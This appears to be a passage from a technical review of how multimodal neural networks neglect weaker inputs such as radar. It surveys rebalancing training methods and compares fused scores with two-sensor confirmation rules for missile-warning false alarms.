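
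Long and colleagues take this as evidence that one input's early lead does permanent damage, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a network may not recover from poor data at the start. Blurring both inputs did the most harm, even though it gave neither an advantage. The experiment does not directly test whether a network also fails to recover when one input takes an early lead and the data are good. The closest evidence is in the two rows where only one input was blurred, which show losses of 7 to 10 points.

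They also tried slowing the stronger encoder's learning early in training while encouraging the two sets of features to correlate. This raised the average scores of four detectors by 0.6 to 1.9 points. The gain fits their explanation, but it is much smaller than the damage from blurring, which suggests that ordinary dominance harmed these detectors relatively little.

If early training matters this much for radar and infrared as well, the order of the training data could affect which sensor a warning model relies on. Training on crude simulated radar returns first and realistic ones later might leave the radar encoder permanently weaker than the infrared encoder. This is an inference, supported here only by the blurring experiments.

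### Radar as the sparse, noisy input

Car radars produce far less data than cameras. In *A Deep Learning-based Radar and Camera Sensor Fusion Architecture for Object Detection*, Nobis, Geisslinger and colleagues (2020) examined part of the nuScenes dataset in which the front radar returned an average of 57 detections per cycle, while the front camera recorded 1.44 million pixels per image. They combined 13 radar cycles, about a second of data, and added them to the image as extra channels. They also fed the radar data into several deeper layers of the network, so training could determine where fusion helped most.

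The camera had another advantage because the network started from weights pretrained on ordinary images. To encourage the network to use radar, Nobis and colleagues blanked the whole camera input in 20% of the training images. A camera-only network reached an mAP of 43.47%, compared with 43.60% for the fused network without blanking and 43.95% with it.

Blanking thus added 0.35 points, which is small enough to be chance. It is also unclear from these scores whether the network neglected radar, because there is no score for radar alone to indicate how much the radar data could have contributed.

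A further test suggests that clutter was a large part of the problem. Nobis and colleagues removed every radar detection outside the objects' true boxes and counted only objects with at least one radar detection. The fused network then reached 55.99%, against 43.03% for the camera-only network. But no real system could apply this filter, because it relies on already knowing where the objects are. Each remaining radar point marked the position of a real object, so the 13-point gain is what nearly perfect filtering might achieve.

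A noisy radar can also make a fused model worse. *LiRaFusion* (Song, Zhao and Skinner, 2024) compared versions of a detector called FUTR3D on nuScenes. The detector scored 59.39% with lidar alone and 58.08% with lidar and radar. A model that ignored radar completely would have kept the lidar-only score, so this one must have used radar, or at least radar must have interfered with its training. Wang and colleagues' video networks likewise did worse with sound than without it.

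Song and colleagues blame a radar encoder that was too simple and fusion that came too late. Their own design merges the lidar and radar points early, then weights every feature between 0 and 1 to reduce the influence of unreliable ones. It reached 60.11%, but the benefit varied with the rest of the network. Radar raised the score for bicycles from 40.3% to 54.8% with one type of output layer, but lowered it from 49.0% to 46.9% with another.

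### Thermal cameras, optical cameras and radar on drones

Telling drones from birds, aircraft and noise is the closest of these tasks to missile warning. Sakellariou, Votis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Sensor Fusion for UAV Classification Based on Feature Maps*, using a thermal camera, an optical camera and a radar set up in an open field in Greece for three days. They trained each sensor's encoder separately, then trained a small fusion network on the extracted features. The radar supplied 1,664 of the 14,208 numbers that entered the final layers.

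They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of detections that are real drones with the share of real drones that the model detects.

| Inputs | Test samples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal | 3,209 | 0.91 |
| Thermal and optical | 2,662 | 0.93 |
| Thermal, optical and radar | 1,956 | 0.95 |

The change in the last step may not be due to radar alone. The test samples shrank at each step because Sakellariou and colleagues dropped every detection they could not match across the sensors, and objects that all three sensors picked up may be easier to classify. They describe thermal as the best single sensor but give no scores for radar or the optical camera alone, so the fused model can't be fully compared with each sensor.

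The way they matched the radar data creates a bigger problem. For each pair of camera images, they chose the nearest radar sample within half a second that had the same label. A thermal image of a drone therefore never appeared with a radar return from a bird, in training or testing. In live use, nobody would know the label in advance, and the sensors would sometimes pick up different objects. Every test case was concordant, and versions A and B of the small warning network could both have scored perfectly on such data while relying on different sensors.

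The study therefore shows that a fused classifier can work well, but it cannot show whether one sensor dominates. The encoders were trained separately, so joint training could not have limited what any of them learned. The fusion network could still have underused radar, as Du and colleagues' linear layer underused motion. Replacing the radar features with their average and rescoring the same 1,956 samples would be a simple test of this.

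Outside researchers would struggle to run such a test, since Sakellariou and colleagues know of no public dataset with simultaneous thermal, optical and radar recordings of drones. Sheeny's 2020 thesis, *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing*, covers both sensor types used in missile warning, but applies them to vehicles in separate experiments.

### How far street scenes and drones resemble missile warning

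The successor to CMT that Cha and colleagues tested searched for objects within 54 metres of the car along each axis, and the drones flew up to 1.3 kilometres from the sensors. An intercontinental missile starts thousands of kilometres away, so the specific patterns that Cao and colleagues found, such as lidar's advantage at 30 to 50 metres, are of no use to a warning model. The tendency to neglect one sensor is more likely to carry over, because the shared error in joint training does not depend on distance.

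Sensor data arrive on different schedules in cars and in missile warning, which affects how dominance should be measured. A car's camera and lidar record the same object almost simultaneously, and a missing sensor is a fault. In missile warning, infrared data normally come first and radar data minutes later, so a model could rely entirely on infrared early in the flight and almost entirely on radar later. Averaged over the whole flight, its reliance would look balanced, even though it never had data from both sensors for the same moment. This is an inference from the order in which the data arrive, but the same kind of averaging hid the traffic cones in Cao and colleagues' data.

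The street-scene detectors were also trained on far more data than a missile-warning model would be. Even the smaller drone study had 17,633 labelled samples for training and validation. A warning team would have only test launches, space launches and simulations. Scarce data worsened the neglect in Zhang and colleagues' late-fusion networks, so neglect could do more harm in a warning model than it did in CMT, which lost a few points of mAP.

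Finally, an error rate that is acceptable on the road or in a drone test could be disastrous in missile warning. The three-sensor drone classifier labelled 92 of 1,521 harmless detections (6%) as drones. If each of NORAD's 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 had concerned one harmless event, a model with the same error rate would have reported about 93 false attacks. A warning model would need a false-alarm rate thousands of times lower. At that level, its value would depend on how it handled rare cases in which one sensor's data strongly supports the wrong answer, and these cases barely affect an average such as mAP or F1.

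## Training methods that rebalance the inputs, and how well they work

Researchers have published many training methods to stop one input from dominating. *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with 17 earlier ones. The main families differ in what they change: the leading encoder's gradient, the loss, the inputs that reach the network, the order in which it learns from them, or whether the encoders train together.

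Published results usually give the accuracy of the fused output, which can rise even if the neglected encoder has not improved. Even when that encoder has improved, its improvement is not enough to predict what the model will do when its inputs disagree.

### Slowing the leading encoder

Peng, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known way to do this in *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, or OGM for short. It suits late-fusion networks with a linear last layer, because the score then splits into one part per input. For each batch of training examples, OGM turns each part into probabilities and adds up the probabilities of the correct answers. For infrared and radar, the ratio of the two sums is

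ρ = (infrared sum) / (radar sum)

If ρ is above 1, infrared leads, and training multiplies the infrared encoder's gradient by

k = 1 − tanh(α × ρ)

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows, and α sets how strongly the method slows the dominant encoder. Suppose infrared alone gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.9 and radar alone gives it 0.6. Then ρ is 1.5, and with α at 0.5, k is about 0.37. The infrared encoder learns at roughly a third of its normal speed, so the shared error stays large for longer and the radar encoder has more to learn from. A variant, OGM-GE, also adds random noise to the gradients, which is meant to help the network generalize.

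The slowdown shrinks as the inputs become more balanced, but it remains large. At a ratio of 1.01, k is 0.53, so even a very slight lead reduces an encoder's learning speed by almost half.

Three teams have tested OGM on CREMA-D, a dataset of acted-emotion clips, with very different results. *MMPareto* (Wei and Hu, 2024) used it as a baseline for its own method. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (Vo, Fayek and Nguyen, 2026) tested OGM-GE with one still frame per clip and with three. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) split the clips so that no test-set information leaked into training.

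| Test on CREMA-D | Ordinary joint training | With OGM or OGM-GE | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Hu | 66.1% | 69.2% | +3.1 |
| Vo and colleagues, three frames | 61.6% | 69.1% | +7.5 |
| Vo and colleagues, one frame | 60.3% | 62.5% | +2.2 |
| Burenko and Vetrov, no leakage | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0 |

Burenko and Vetrov report that leakage has inflated several published results on this dataset. Leakage may not explain the differences in the table, since the teams also prepared their data and networks differently. Vo and colleagues found that OGM-GE lowered accuracy from 79.1% to 77.3% on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of action videos on which the two encoders were already almost equally good. Sharply slowing the training of an encoder that is only slightly ahead could well have this effect.

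### A separate loss for each input

Another remedy is to give each encoder a loss of its own, as Wang and colleagues did in Gradient-Blending. The simplest version adds the losses with equal weights:

total loss = joint loss + infrared loss + radar loss

In the small network's example, infrared had already brought the probability of an attack to 99%, but the radar loss would still have an error of −0.6. The radar encoder would therefore get its full correction no matter how well infrared did.

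Wei and Hu found that this simple version raised accuracy from 66.1% to 71.1% on CREMA-D and from 64.6% to 68.3% on Kinetics-Sounds, more than OGM did on either.

Each encoder now receives two gradients, one from the joint loss and one from its own loss, and these can conflict. Wei and Hu observed such conflicts in the video encoder on both datasets, often early in training. For example, if a radar encoder has two weights, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the joint loss and (−2, 2) for the radar loss, their sum is (−1, 2). Gradient descent moves against this sum, so it increases the first weight and raises the joint loss.

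Wei and Hu's algorithm, MMPareto, handles a conflict in three steps:

1. It finds the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, using weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Here the weights are 10/13 and 3/13, and the average is (0.31, 0.46). A small step against it lowers both losses.
2. It stretches the average to the length of the plain sum, which gives (1.24, 1.86).
3. It multiplies the result by a constant, 1.5 in the experiments.

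If the gradients do not conflict, the algorithm adds them as usual and then applies the constant.

The stretching matters because the shortest average gives most weight to the smaller gradient, which usually comes from the joint loss. Training then takes small steps with little random variation, and Wei and Hu argue that this variation helps a network generalize. Without stretching, the shortest average reached 66.6% on Kinetics-Sounds, below plain addition. MMPareto reached 70.1% on Kinetics-Sounds and 75.1% on CREMA-D.

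Some of that gain may come from taking larger steps. PCGrad, an older method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient without enlarging the result, reached 69.1% on Kinetics-Sounds. Its improvement over plain addition was a little under half of MMPareto's. When other groups tested MMPareto, it still helped on CREMA-D, by 4.5 points (Burenko and Vetrov) and 3.9 points (Vo and colleagues), but Vo and colleagues measured a loss of 0.8 points on Kinetics-Sounds.

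### Withholding an input, or taking turns

Engineers can also blank out one input in some of the training steps, a technique called modality dropout. When infrared is blank, the error depends on radar alone, so the radar encoder is trained much as it would be with a separate loss. Nobis and colleagues blanked the camera input in their radar-camera detector and gained 0.35 points. The network also learns to answer from whichever input remains, which is useful if a sensor fails. Judging from how the technique works, however, it could also teach a missile-warning model to give a confident answer without radar.

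Wu and colleagues adapted the idea to intermediate fusion. In some training steps, they replace the factors that the fusion modules apply to one branch with the recent average of those factors, so the branch can reduce its error only by making better use of its own input. One version of their method chooses randomly between ordinary steps and steps that isolate one of the branches.

Their main algorithm chooses the branch by measuring how fast the network learns from each input. At every ordinary step it computes an update size, the squared length of the gradient divided by the squared length of the weights. It keeps running totals for each encoder and for the fusion layers that feed each branch. For the gesture network it then computes

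speed difference = ln(depth-to-colour fusion total / colour encoder total) − ln(colour-to-depth fusion total / depth encoder total)

Suppose the first two totals are 8 and 2 and the last two are both 3. The difference is ln 4 − ln 1, about 1.39, so the network is learning faster from depth. Because the difference exceeds the tolerance of 0.1, the next five steps isolate the colour branch and make it learn from colour. The algorithm then takes an ordinary step and checks again.

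The table gives the average accuracy of three runs and, after the ± sign, their standard deviation.

| Task | Ordinary joint training | Random choice of branch | Choice by learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured and grey digits | 45.3% ± 0.5 | 74.1% ± 2.8 | 91.0% ± 1.2 |
| 3D objects | 90.1% ± 0.6 | 91.4% ± 0.1 | 91.4% ± 0.3 |
| Gestures | 79.8% ± 1.1 | 79.9% ± 0.9 | 80.2% ± 0.7 |
| Gestures, pretrained | 83.2% ± 0.2 | 82.6% ± 0.8 | 83.8% ± 1.5 |

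The gain on the digits is very large, and the gain on the 3D objects is small but probably real. Both gains on gestures are smaller than the variation between runs.

More even use of the inputs did not by itself make the gesture networks more accurate. Random choice cut the average difference between the utilization rates from about 0.4 to 0.1, while the main algorithm cut it only to 0.3. Yet the network trained with random choice was, if anything, slightly less accurate than the one trained with the main algorithm.

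### Training the encoders separately

Training encoders separately prevents them from interfering with each other's learning. Burenko and Vetrov trained a complete network on each input and averaged the networks' logits. They compared these ensembles with joint networks that had the same number of weights.

On the leak-free version of CREMA-D, one audio network and one video network combined reached 71.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Ordinary joint training reached 56.7%, and the best of six rebalancing methods reached 65.0%. Even two video networks without audio reached 62.8%. Du and colleagues' separate networks had also beaten their fusion layer on UCF101, though by less.

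Leaving out a very weak input can work even better. Burenko and Vetrov built an artificial task from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, by pairing two photographs of the same category. One input drew on 95% of the collection and the other on 5%. A pair of networks trained only on the stronger input reached 78.5% accuracy, a pair with one network trained on each input reached 74.1%, and a network trained jointly on both inputs reached 34.0%. With four or more networks, including the weaker input gave better results than leaving it out.

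The ensemble gives each input a number of networks proportional to 1 / loss, where the loss is measured on held-out examples. For example, if an infrared network has a loss of 0.2 and a radar network has a loss of 0.6, an ensemble of four would contain three infrared networks and one radar network. Infrared would then have three of the four votes, even though nothing had held the radar encoder back during training.

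Training a separate network on each input does worse when the answer depends on how the inputs combine. In the Hateful Memes dataset, a harmless picture and a harmless caption can be offensive together. A joint network reached 72.4%, compared with 71.3% for text alone and 51.4% for pictures alone, and it also beat the ensembles. A missile-warning ensemble would have a similar weakness, because none of its networks could check whether a radar track leads back to where the plume appeared.

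### Do the methods correct the right thing?

*The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Kaffeza, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2026) makes the broadest criticism of these methods. It tested OGM and several others on CMU-MOSI and the larger CMU-MOSEI, two collections of videos in which people give opinions, and found that none reliably beat ordinary joint training. The study ran each method five times on the same simple network, with a learning rate tuned for that method. On CMU-MOSI, OGM gained 0.7 points with text and video but lost 1.6 with audio and video. ReconBoost, which trains the encoders in turn, gained 0.4 points with text and video but lost 7.6 with audio and video.

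When Kaffeza and colleagues averaged the probabilities from separately trained networks, the result was 1.0 point below joint training for text and video and 7.0 points below for audio and video. Burenko and Vetrov found it crucial to average logits instead, which may account for part of the disagreement between the two studies.

Kaffeza and colleagues argue that losses and gradients measure how quickly a network fits an input, not how much the input helps on new data. To show this, they built a task in which the label was sometimes in one input and sometimes in the other, and only the two together revealed which. Networks given only one input scored no more than about 54%. A joint network scored 88%, but adding OGM lowered this to 76% because it disturbed encoders that had to learn together.

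Their results on real data may understate what OGM can do, because the main comparison used the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. As Vo and colleagues point out, this cancels most of any factor that a method applies to an encoder's gradient, so OGM may hardly have slowed the leading encoder. This explanation does not apply to ReconBoost, which also failed to beat joint training on CMU-MOSEI with plain gradient descent. The study is good evidence that engineers should not expect a gain on a new task, but weaker evidence that slowing the leading encoder never works.

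Vo and colleagues argue that most methods decide which encoder is behind using signals that the leading input has already distorted, such as the joint loss, its gradients or the fused model's predictions. They instead train a small linear classifier on each encoder's features, without letting its error affect the encoder, and give a larger gradient to the encoder whose classifier does worse. With two inputs, the formula for this boost divides the gap between the classifiers by itself, so the boost soon approaches a fixed factor, 1.5 or 1.75, regardless of the gap's size.

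This boost alone raised accuracy on CREMA-D from 61.6% to 62.7%, which is within the variation between runs. Combining it with OGM-GE raised accuracy to 71.5%, compared with 69.1% for OGM-GE alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from OGM-GE, which uses the supposedly distorted signal. The distortion may be real, but on this dataset it did not stop OGM-GE from slowing the right encoder. A factor of 1.75 is also small compared with the sixtyfold loss of correction in the small network's example.

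Gu and colleagues found that the timing of the correction matters. They saved 50 snapshots of a network during ordinary training on CREMA-D, then continued training from each one with and without rebalancing. Corrections guided by two existing signals mostly helped early in training but did harm later, even though both signals still showed audio well ahead of video. Gu and colleagues conclude that such signals register natural differences between inputs as a lag in learning. Their own signal compares each encoder with the same encoder trained alone. By that measure, video eventually caught up with audio, and corrections based on it helped at the majority of the snapshots.

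Another objection is that rebalancing during training improves the encoders, but the finished model still relies on them unequally. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* makes this claim about earlier methods but measures the effect only in its own model, which was trained on CREMA-D with a separate loss for each input. Removing audio changed that model's logits four times as much as removing video did. Other methods could plausibly have the same bias, since Du and colleagues' fusion layer made little use of motion even though both encoders were good.

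The proposed correction reduces the weight of the input the model relies on most while the model is in use. With noise added to half of the CREMA-D samples, the full method reached 67.5%, compared with 64.1% without this correction.

### The case against equal use

The methods above assume that a model should use its inputs more evenly. Wei, Luo and Luo (2025) dispute that in *Improving Multimodal Learning via Imbalanced Learning*, which introduced asymmetric representation learning (ARL). According to *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), ARL is based on the argument that perfect balance is not always optimal, and it adjusts training to the variance and bias of each input's predictions.

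Weighting two sensors equally can give a worse estimate than using the better one alone. Suppose both estimate the same quantity with independent errors, and the error variance is 1 for infrared and 4 for radar. An equal average has a variance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25, which is worse than infrared alone. Weights of 0.8 for infrared and 0.2 for radar reduce the variance to 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.80, the lowest possible. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on CREMA-D fell once they pushed the inputs' shares too close together.

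The argument justifies giving radar less weight, but it does not justify an undertrained radar encoder. A better encoder would lower radar's variance, which would justify giving radar more weight. It therefore makes sense to train each encoder as well as possible and then set the weights by performance on held-out data, as Kaffeza and colleagues also recommend.

Even the best fixed weights may suit many individual cases badly. On CMU-MOSI, Kaffeza and colleagues reached 79.9% accuracy with the best single set of weights and 88.6% when they chose the best weights for each example. They made those choices knowing the right answers, so 88.6% is an upper limit that no working system could count on reaching.

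### Which methods improve the weaker encoder

Wei and Hu tested the video encoder alone after training with each method. Video was the weaker input on both datasets. The table includes adaptive gradient modulation (AGM), which scales gradients by each input's estimated contribution to the answer.

| Training | CREMA-D, fused | CREMA-D, video encoder | Kinetics-Sounds, fused | Kinetics-Sounds, video encoder |
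|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | – | 56.1% | – | 49.2% |
| Ordinary joint training | 66.1% | 36.6% | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| AGM | 70.1% | 37.5% | 66.2% | 34.8% |
| Wu and colleagues' algorithm | 67.6% | 38.2% | 65.3% | 36.0% |
| OGM | 69.2% | 40.1% | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| Equal loss for each input | 71.1% | 51.3% | 68.3% | 40.6% |
| MMPareto | 75.1% | 55.2% | 70.1% | 53.1% |
| Separate training, then joint | 71.5% | 60.2% | 68.8% | 50.1% |

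Only the methods that give the video encoder its own loss brought it close to its performance when trained alone. OGM and Wu and colleagues' algorithm each improved it by less than four points. AGM raised the fused accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds while the video encoder got slightly worse, so anyone who looked only at the fused score would have wrongly concluded that the model was neglecting video less.

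The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. Wei and Hu tested Wu and colleagues' algorithm with late fusion, although it was designed for intermediate fusion. They also found that Wang and colleagues' loss weighting raised the video encoder to 52.2% on CREMA-D, but Vo and colleagues found that it made the weaker encoder worse. When Vo and colleagues combined their own boost with OGM-GE, it improved the weaker encoder by 9.4 points and lowered the stronger one by only 0.8 points.

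### Tests in which the inputs disagree

The coloured digits are the main test of this kind because the colour often indicates the wrong digit in the test data. Wei and Hu also used them, with late fusion. Ordinary joint training reached 60.5% accuracy, equal losses for each input reached 75.7%, and MMPareto reached 81.9%. Wu and colleagues' algorithm reached 91.0%, but the two teams' networks differ too much for a direct comparison.

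None of these models matched the 99.1% accuracy of a network that received only the grey images. The grey branch of Wu and colleagues' rebalanced networks reached 99.2%, so it had learned the task as well as the grey-only network. The remaining errors arose because the final answer averaged that branch's output with the misleading colour branch's. For missile warning, this suggests that a confident error from the infrared data could still override the output of a fully trained radar encoder.

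OGM-GE failed a harsher test by Kaffeza and colleagues. One input contained a cue that predicted the label perfectly in training but not in testing, while the other input was reliable throughout. OGM-GE identified the misleading input and strongly slowed its encoder's training, but test accuracy was 10.1%, the same as without the correction. The cue was presumably so easy to learn that slowing the encoder only delayed the point at which the misleading input became dominant.

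Tests with added noise, like those in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, are easier than tests with conflicting inputs, because noise makes an input less informative but does not usually make it point clearly to a wrong answer. Burenko and Vetrov's paired photographs always belonged to the same category, so their success does not show what an ensemble would predict when its inputs conflict.

In each of the two tests with misleading cues, the same input was reliable in every example, so a model could have passed by always relying on that input. In missile warning, either radar or infrared can be wrong, so a model would have to determine which sensor to rely on in each case.

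## The difference between a high fused score and confirmation by two sensors

Under a two-sensor rule, an attack counts as confirmed only if both radar and infrared report it, however strong one sensor's evidence is. Applying the rule does not require anyone to work out which sensor is right when they disagree. But in a fused score, a large contribution from one sensor can outweigh a zero or negative contribution from the other.

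Better training does not remove this difference, because a rebalanced model still adds up the sensors' contributions.

### Three models that pass the same test

Let I be 1 when infrared reports a launch and 0 when it does not, and let R be the same for radar. Consider three simple models:

- Model A: logit = 6I + 0.5R − 3
- Model B: logit = 6I + 6R − 3
- Model C: logit = 6I + 6R − 9

The table gives the probability of an attack that each model produces.

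| Reports | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensor | 5% | 5% | 0.01% |
| Infrared only | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| Radar only | 8% | 95% | 5% |
| Both sensors | 97% | 99.99% | 95% |

With a cutoff of 50%, model A's output depends only on infrared. Model B raises an alarm if either sensor reports a launch, and model C only if both do.

All three models are right in every concordant case, so each would score 100% on test data like the drone study's. If half of the concordant cases are attacks, B and C also have the same average cross-entropy loss, 0.024, so the data give no reason to prefer the one that requires two reports.

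Model B is also perfectly balanced, yet a report from one sensor is enough to produce 95%. It would have given that score for the false reports from the Soviet satellites in 1983 and the Mount Hebo radar in 1979. Model C, which has the same weights and differs only in its constant, would have given 5% both times. A balanced model can therefore give a high score without confirmation by both sensors.

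Even model C works as a two-sensor rule only because I and R cannot exceed 1. The features in a real network vary in strength. If an unusually bright flash produced an infrared feature of 2 while the radar feature stayed at 0, model C's logit would be 12 − 9 = 3, which again gives 95%. To enforce confirmation, a system has to check each sensor against its own threshold, or use the lower of two separate scores.

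### The ideal combination has the same property

Engineers have studied these rules for decades as distributed detection. An AND rule requires every sensor to report the event, and an OR rule requires only one. Kovattana analysed the two-sensor AND rule in 1973, according to *Optimal data fusion strategies using multiple-sensor detection systems* (Aziz, Tummala and Cristi, 1997). Chair and Varshney later derived the rule that minimizes the expected loss from errors. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) explains that this rule weights each sensor's yes-or-no report according to its rates of missed events and false alarms, adds up the weighted reports, and compares the sum with a threshold.

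Written as a logit, the ideal sum is

logit = ln(prior odds of an attack) + infrared evidence + radar evidence

The prior odds are the odds before either sensor's output is known. Each sensor's evidence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of its output in an attack to the probability of the same output in a harmless event. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rule is exact only if the engineers know these probabilities and the sensors' errors are independent.

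Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor detects 95% of attacks, and that infrared gives a false report in 1 of 1,000 harmless events and radar in 1 of 100. An infrared report then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 / 0.001 = 950. The absence of a radar report multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.99, or about 1/20. Together they multiply the odds by about 48, so the infrared report outweighs the missing radar report. The final probability also depends on how common attacks are among the events the system examines.

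| Attacks among events examined | Infrared only | Radar only | Both sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 83% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 35% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 5% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% | 8% |

The weights are the same in every row, about 9.9 for infrared and 7.5 for radar. The constant falls from −6.0 in the first row to −12.9 in the fourth, much as it did between models B and C. A network trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events would learn something close to the first row, where infrared alone is enough for a score of 98%. Engineers could correct the constant afterwards if they knew how common attacks are, but nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so they have no data from which to measure the rate.

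In the last row, both sensors report an attack, but the probability is only 8%. Confirmation by two sensors and a high probability can therefore each occur without the other.

Requiring both sensors to report an attack can be the best rule. Viswanathan and Varshney show that, if the sensors' errors are independent, an additional report of an attack should never make the system less likely to declare one. For two yes-or-no sensors, this leaves only four rules that use the reports at all: either sensor, both sensors, infrared alone or radar alone. Models A, B and C implement three of them. Which rule is best depends on the sensors' error rates, the prior odds of an attack and how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack. If 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, requiring both reports is best as long as a false alarm is between about one twentieth and 90 times as bad as a missed attack.

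The Neyman–Pearson rule, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) presents as an alternative, doesn't require a value for that ratio, which few people would want to specify. It sets a limit on the rate of false alarms and detects as many real events as possible within that limit. But the limit applies to the system's total rate, so a single sensor could still trigger an alarm.

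### False alarms under each rule

Given the error rates above, a commander who treats every alarm from model A as confirmation by two sensors would expect a false alarm in 1 of 100,000 harmless events (1/1,000 × 1/100). But the infrared input determines model A's answer, so the real rate is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher.

| Rule | Model | False alarms per 100,000 harmless events | Attacks missed |
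|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared decides | A | 100 | 5% |
| Either sensor is enough | B | 1,099 | 0.25% |
| Both sensors required | C | 1 | 9.75% |

Suppose the system examined 1,544 harmless events a year, the number of routine conferences in 1979. Model B would produce about 17 false alarms a year, model A about three every two years, and model C one every 65 years. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses Poisson processes, which describe random events at a steady average rate, to study how false alarms could start a war. If the false alarms here follow such a process, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 14% with model C and almost 100% with model A.

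Model C's figure is very sensitive to the assumption of independent errors. Kam, Zhu and Gray (1992), in *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, extended the weighted rule to sensors whose errors are correlated. If the correlation between false reports is ρ, and p₁ and p₂ are the two false-alarm rates, then

probability of two false reports = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

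A correlation of only 0.03 between the sensors' errors raises the rate of double errors from 1 in 100,000 to about 10 in 100,000. A correlation this weak would be hard to detect, because engineers would have to observe a very large number of harmless events to record even a few double errors.

Requiring both sensors to report a launch limits false alarms even if their errors are not independent. The two cannot give false reports together more often than the better one gives them at all, so the rate here could never exceed 1 in 1,000. The rule also limits false alarms when one sensor fails badly. If sunlight caused infrared to report a launch in every harmless event and radar were unaffected, model C would raise a false alarm in 1 event out of 100, while models A and B would raise one every time.

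### The price of requiring both

Model C's 9.75% miss rate applies to single events. A raid of several hundred missiles would give each sensor many chances to detect something, so the extra misses would matter mainly for small attacks.

Burglar alarms involve the same choice with similar sensors. A 2017 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes indoor alarms that combine a passive infrared sensor with a microwave sensor, which uses reflected radio waves to detect movement. Most of these alarms go off only if both sensors detect something within a few seconds of each other. This reduces nuisance alarms but makes the device less sensitive to real intruders, and the NRC does not normally recommend it for high-security sites. It prefers two separate sensors, each placed where it works best. The infrared sensor works best when an intruder walks across its field of view, and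 the microwave sensor when the intruder walks toward or away from it.

The recommendation does not apply directly to missile warning, because a guard can usually check a false burglar alarm with little trouble. Missile warning would still need a time window, and it would have to be many minutes long, since radar detects an intercontinental missile long after the satellites do. A longer window lets in more coincidences. Suppose each sensor produces one random false report a day. If a radar report has to follow an infrared report within five seconds, a chance pair will occur about once in 47 years. If the limit is 20 minutes, one will occur about every 72 days. A system could exclude most of these pairs by also requiring the radar track to lead back to the place where the satellites detected the plume.

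Waiting for the second sensor uses up time that leaders may want for their decision. An AND rule delays the warning until the slower sensor reports, whereas an OR rule allows it as soon as the faster one does. According to a June 2023 article in War on the Rocks, the American launch-under-attack posture adopted in 1979 required Minuteman missiles to launch within 30 minutes of reliable warning. Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which left at most 25 for everything else, including detection by satellites and radar and assessment by operators. If radar confirmation arrived 10 or 15 minutes after the satellite report, about half of that time would be gone. Whether this delay counts against the AND rule depends on one's view of launching under attack, since a government willing to absorb a first strike before responding could wait for both sensors.

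### The case for a fused score

A fused score can recover many of the missed attacks because it uses the strength of each sensor's evidence. Under an AND rule, a radar return just below the threshold counts the same as no return. Abdelkader and colleagues report that systems that reduce each sensor's data to yes or no generally detect less than systems that pass on a graded score, especially when signals are weak.

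An idealized calculation illustrates the difference. In it, each sensor's reading follows a bell curve, with the averages for attacks and harmless events far enough apart to produce the error rates above. The fused score is the ideal weighted sum of the two readings.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared alone | 1 in 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Both required, with lower thresholds | 1 in 1,000 | 98.8% |
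| Ideal fused score | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Both required, with the original thresholds | 1 in 100,000 | 90.3% |
| Ideal fused score | 1 in 100,000 | 97.2% |

At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the fused score misses less than a third as many attacks as the two-sensor rule, which is a strong argument for using it. The second row gives some support to the two-sensor rule. If the thresholds are low enough that infrared gives false reports in 1 of 100 events and radar in 1 of 10, requiring both sensors to report detects more attacks than infrared alone, with no more false alarms. The two-sensor rule therefore misses some attacks because its thresholds were set for sensors working alone.

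The fused score gets its advantage partly by letting one sensor override the other. In the last row, even if the radar reading is exactly average for a harmless event, the system will raise an alarm if the infrared reading is 18% further above its harmless average than a typical attack's would be. Under the assumed bell curve, harmless events almost never reach that level. But sunlight on high clouds may not follow that curve, and a score that is ideal for the assumed distribution can be badly wrong about an event outside it.

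Engineers would also find it very hard to show that a fused score achieves such a low false-alarm rate. Abdelkader and colleagues warn that a low training loss does not establish the rate for new sensors or communication links. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, engineers would need about 300,000 independent harmless events with no false alarms, which would take 194 years at 1,544 events a year. Simulation could supply more cases, but only of errors its designers had thought of. For a two-sensor rule, engineers could measure each sensor's rate on a few thousand events and multiply the results, again assuming independent errors.

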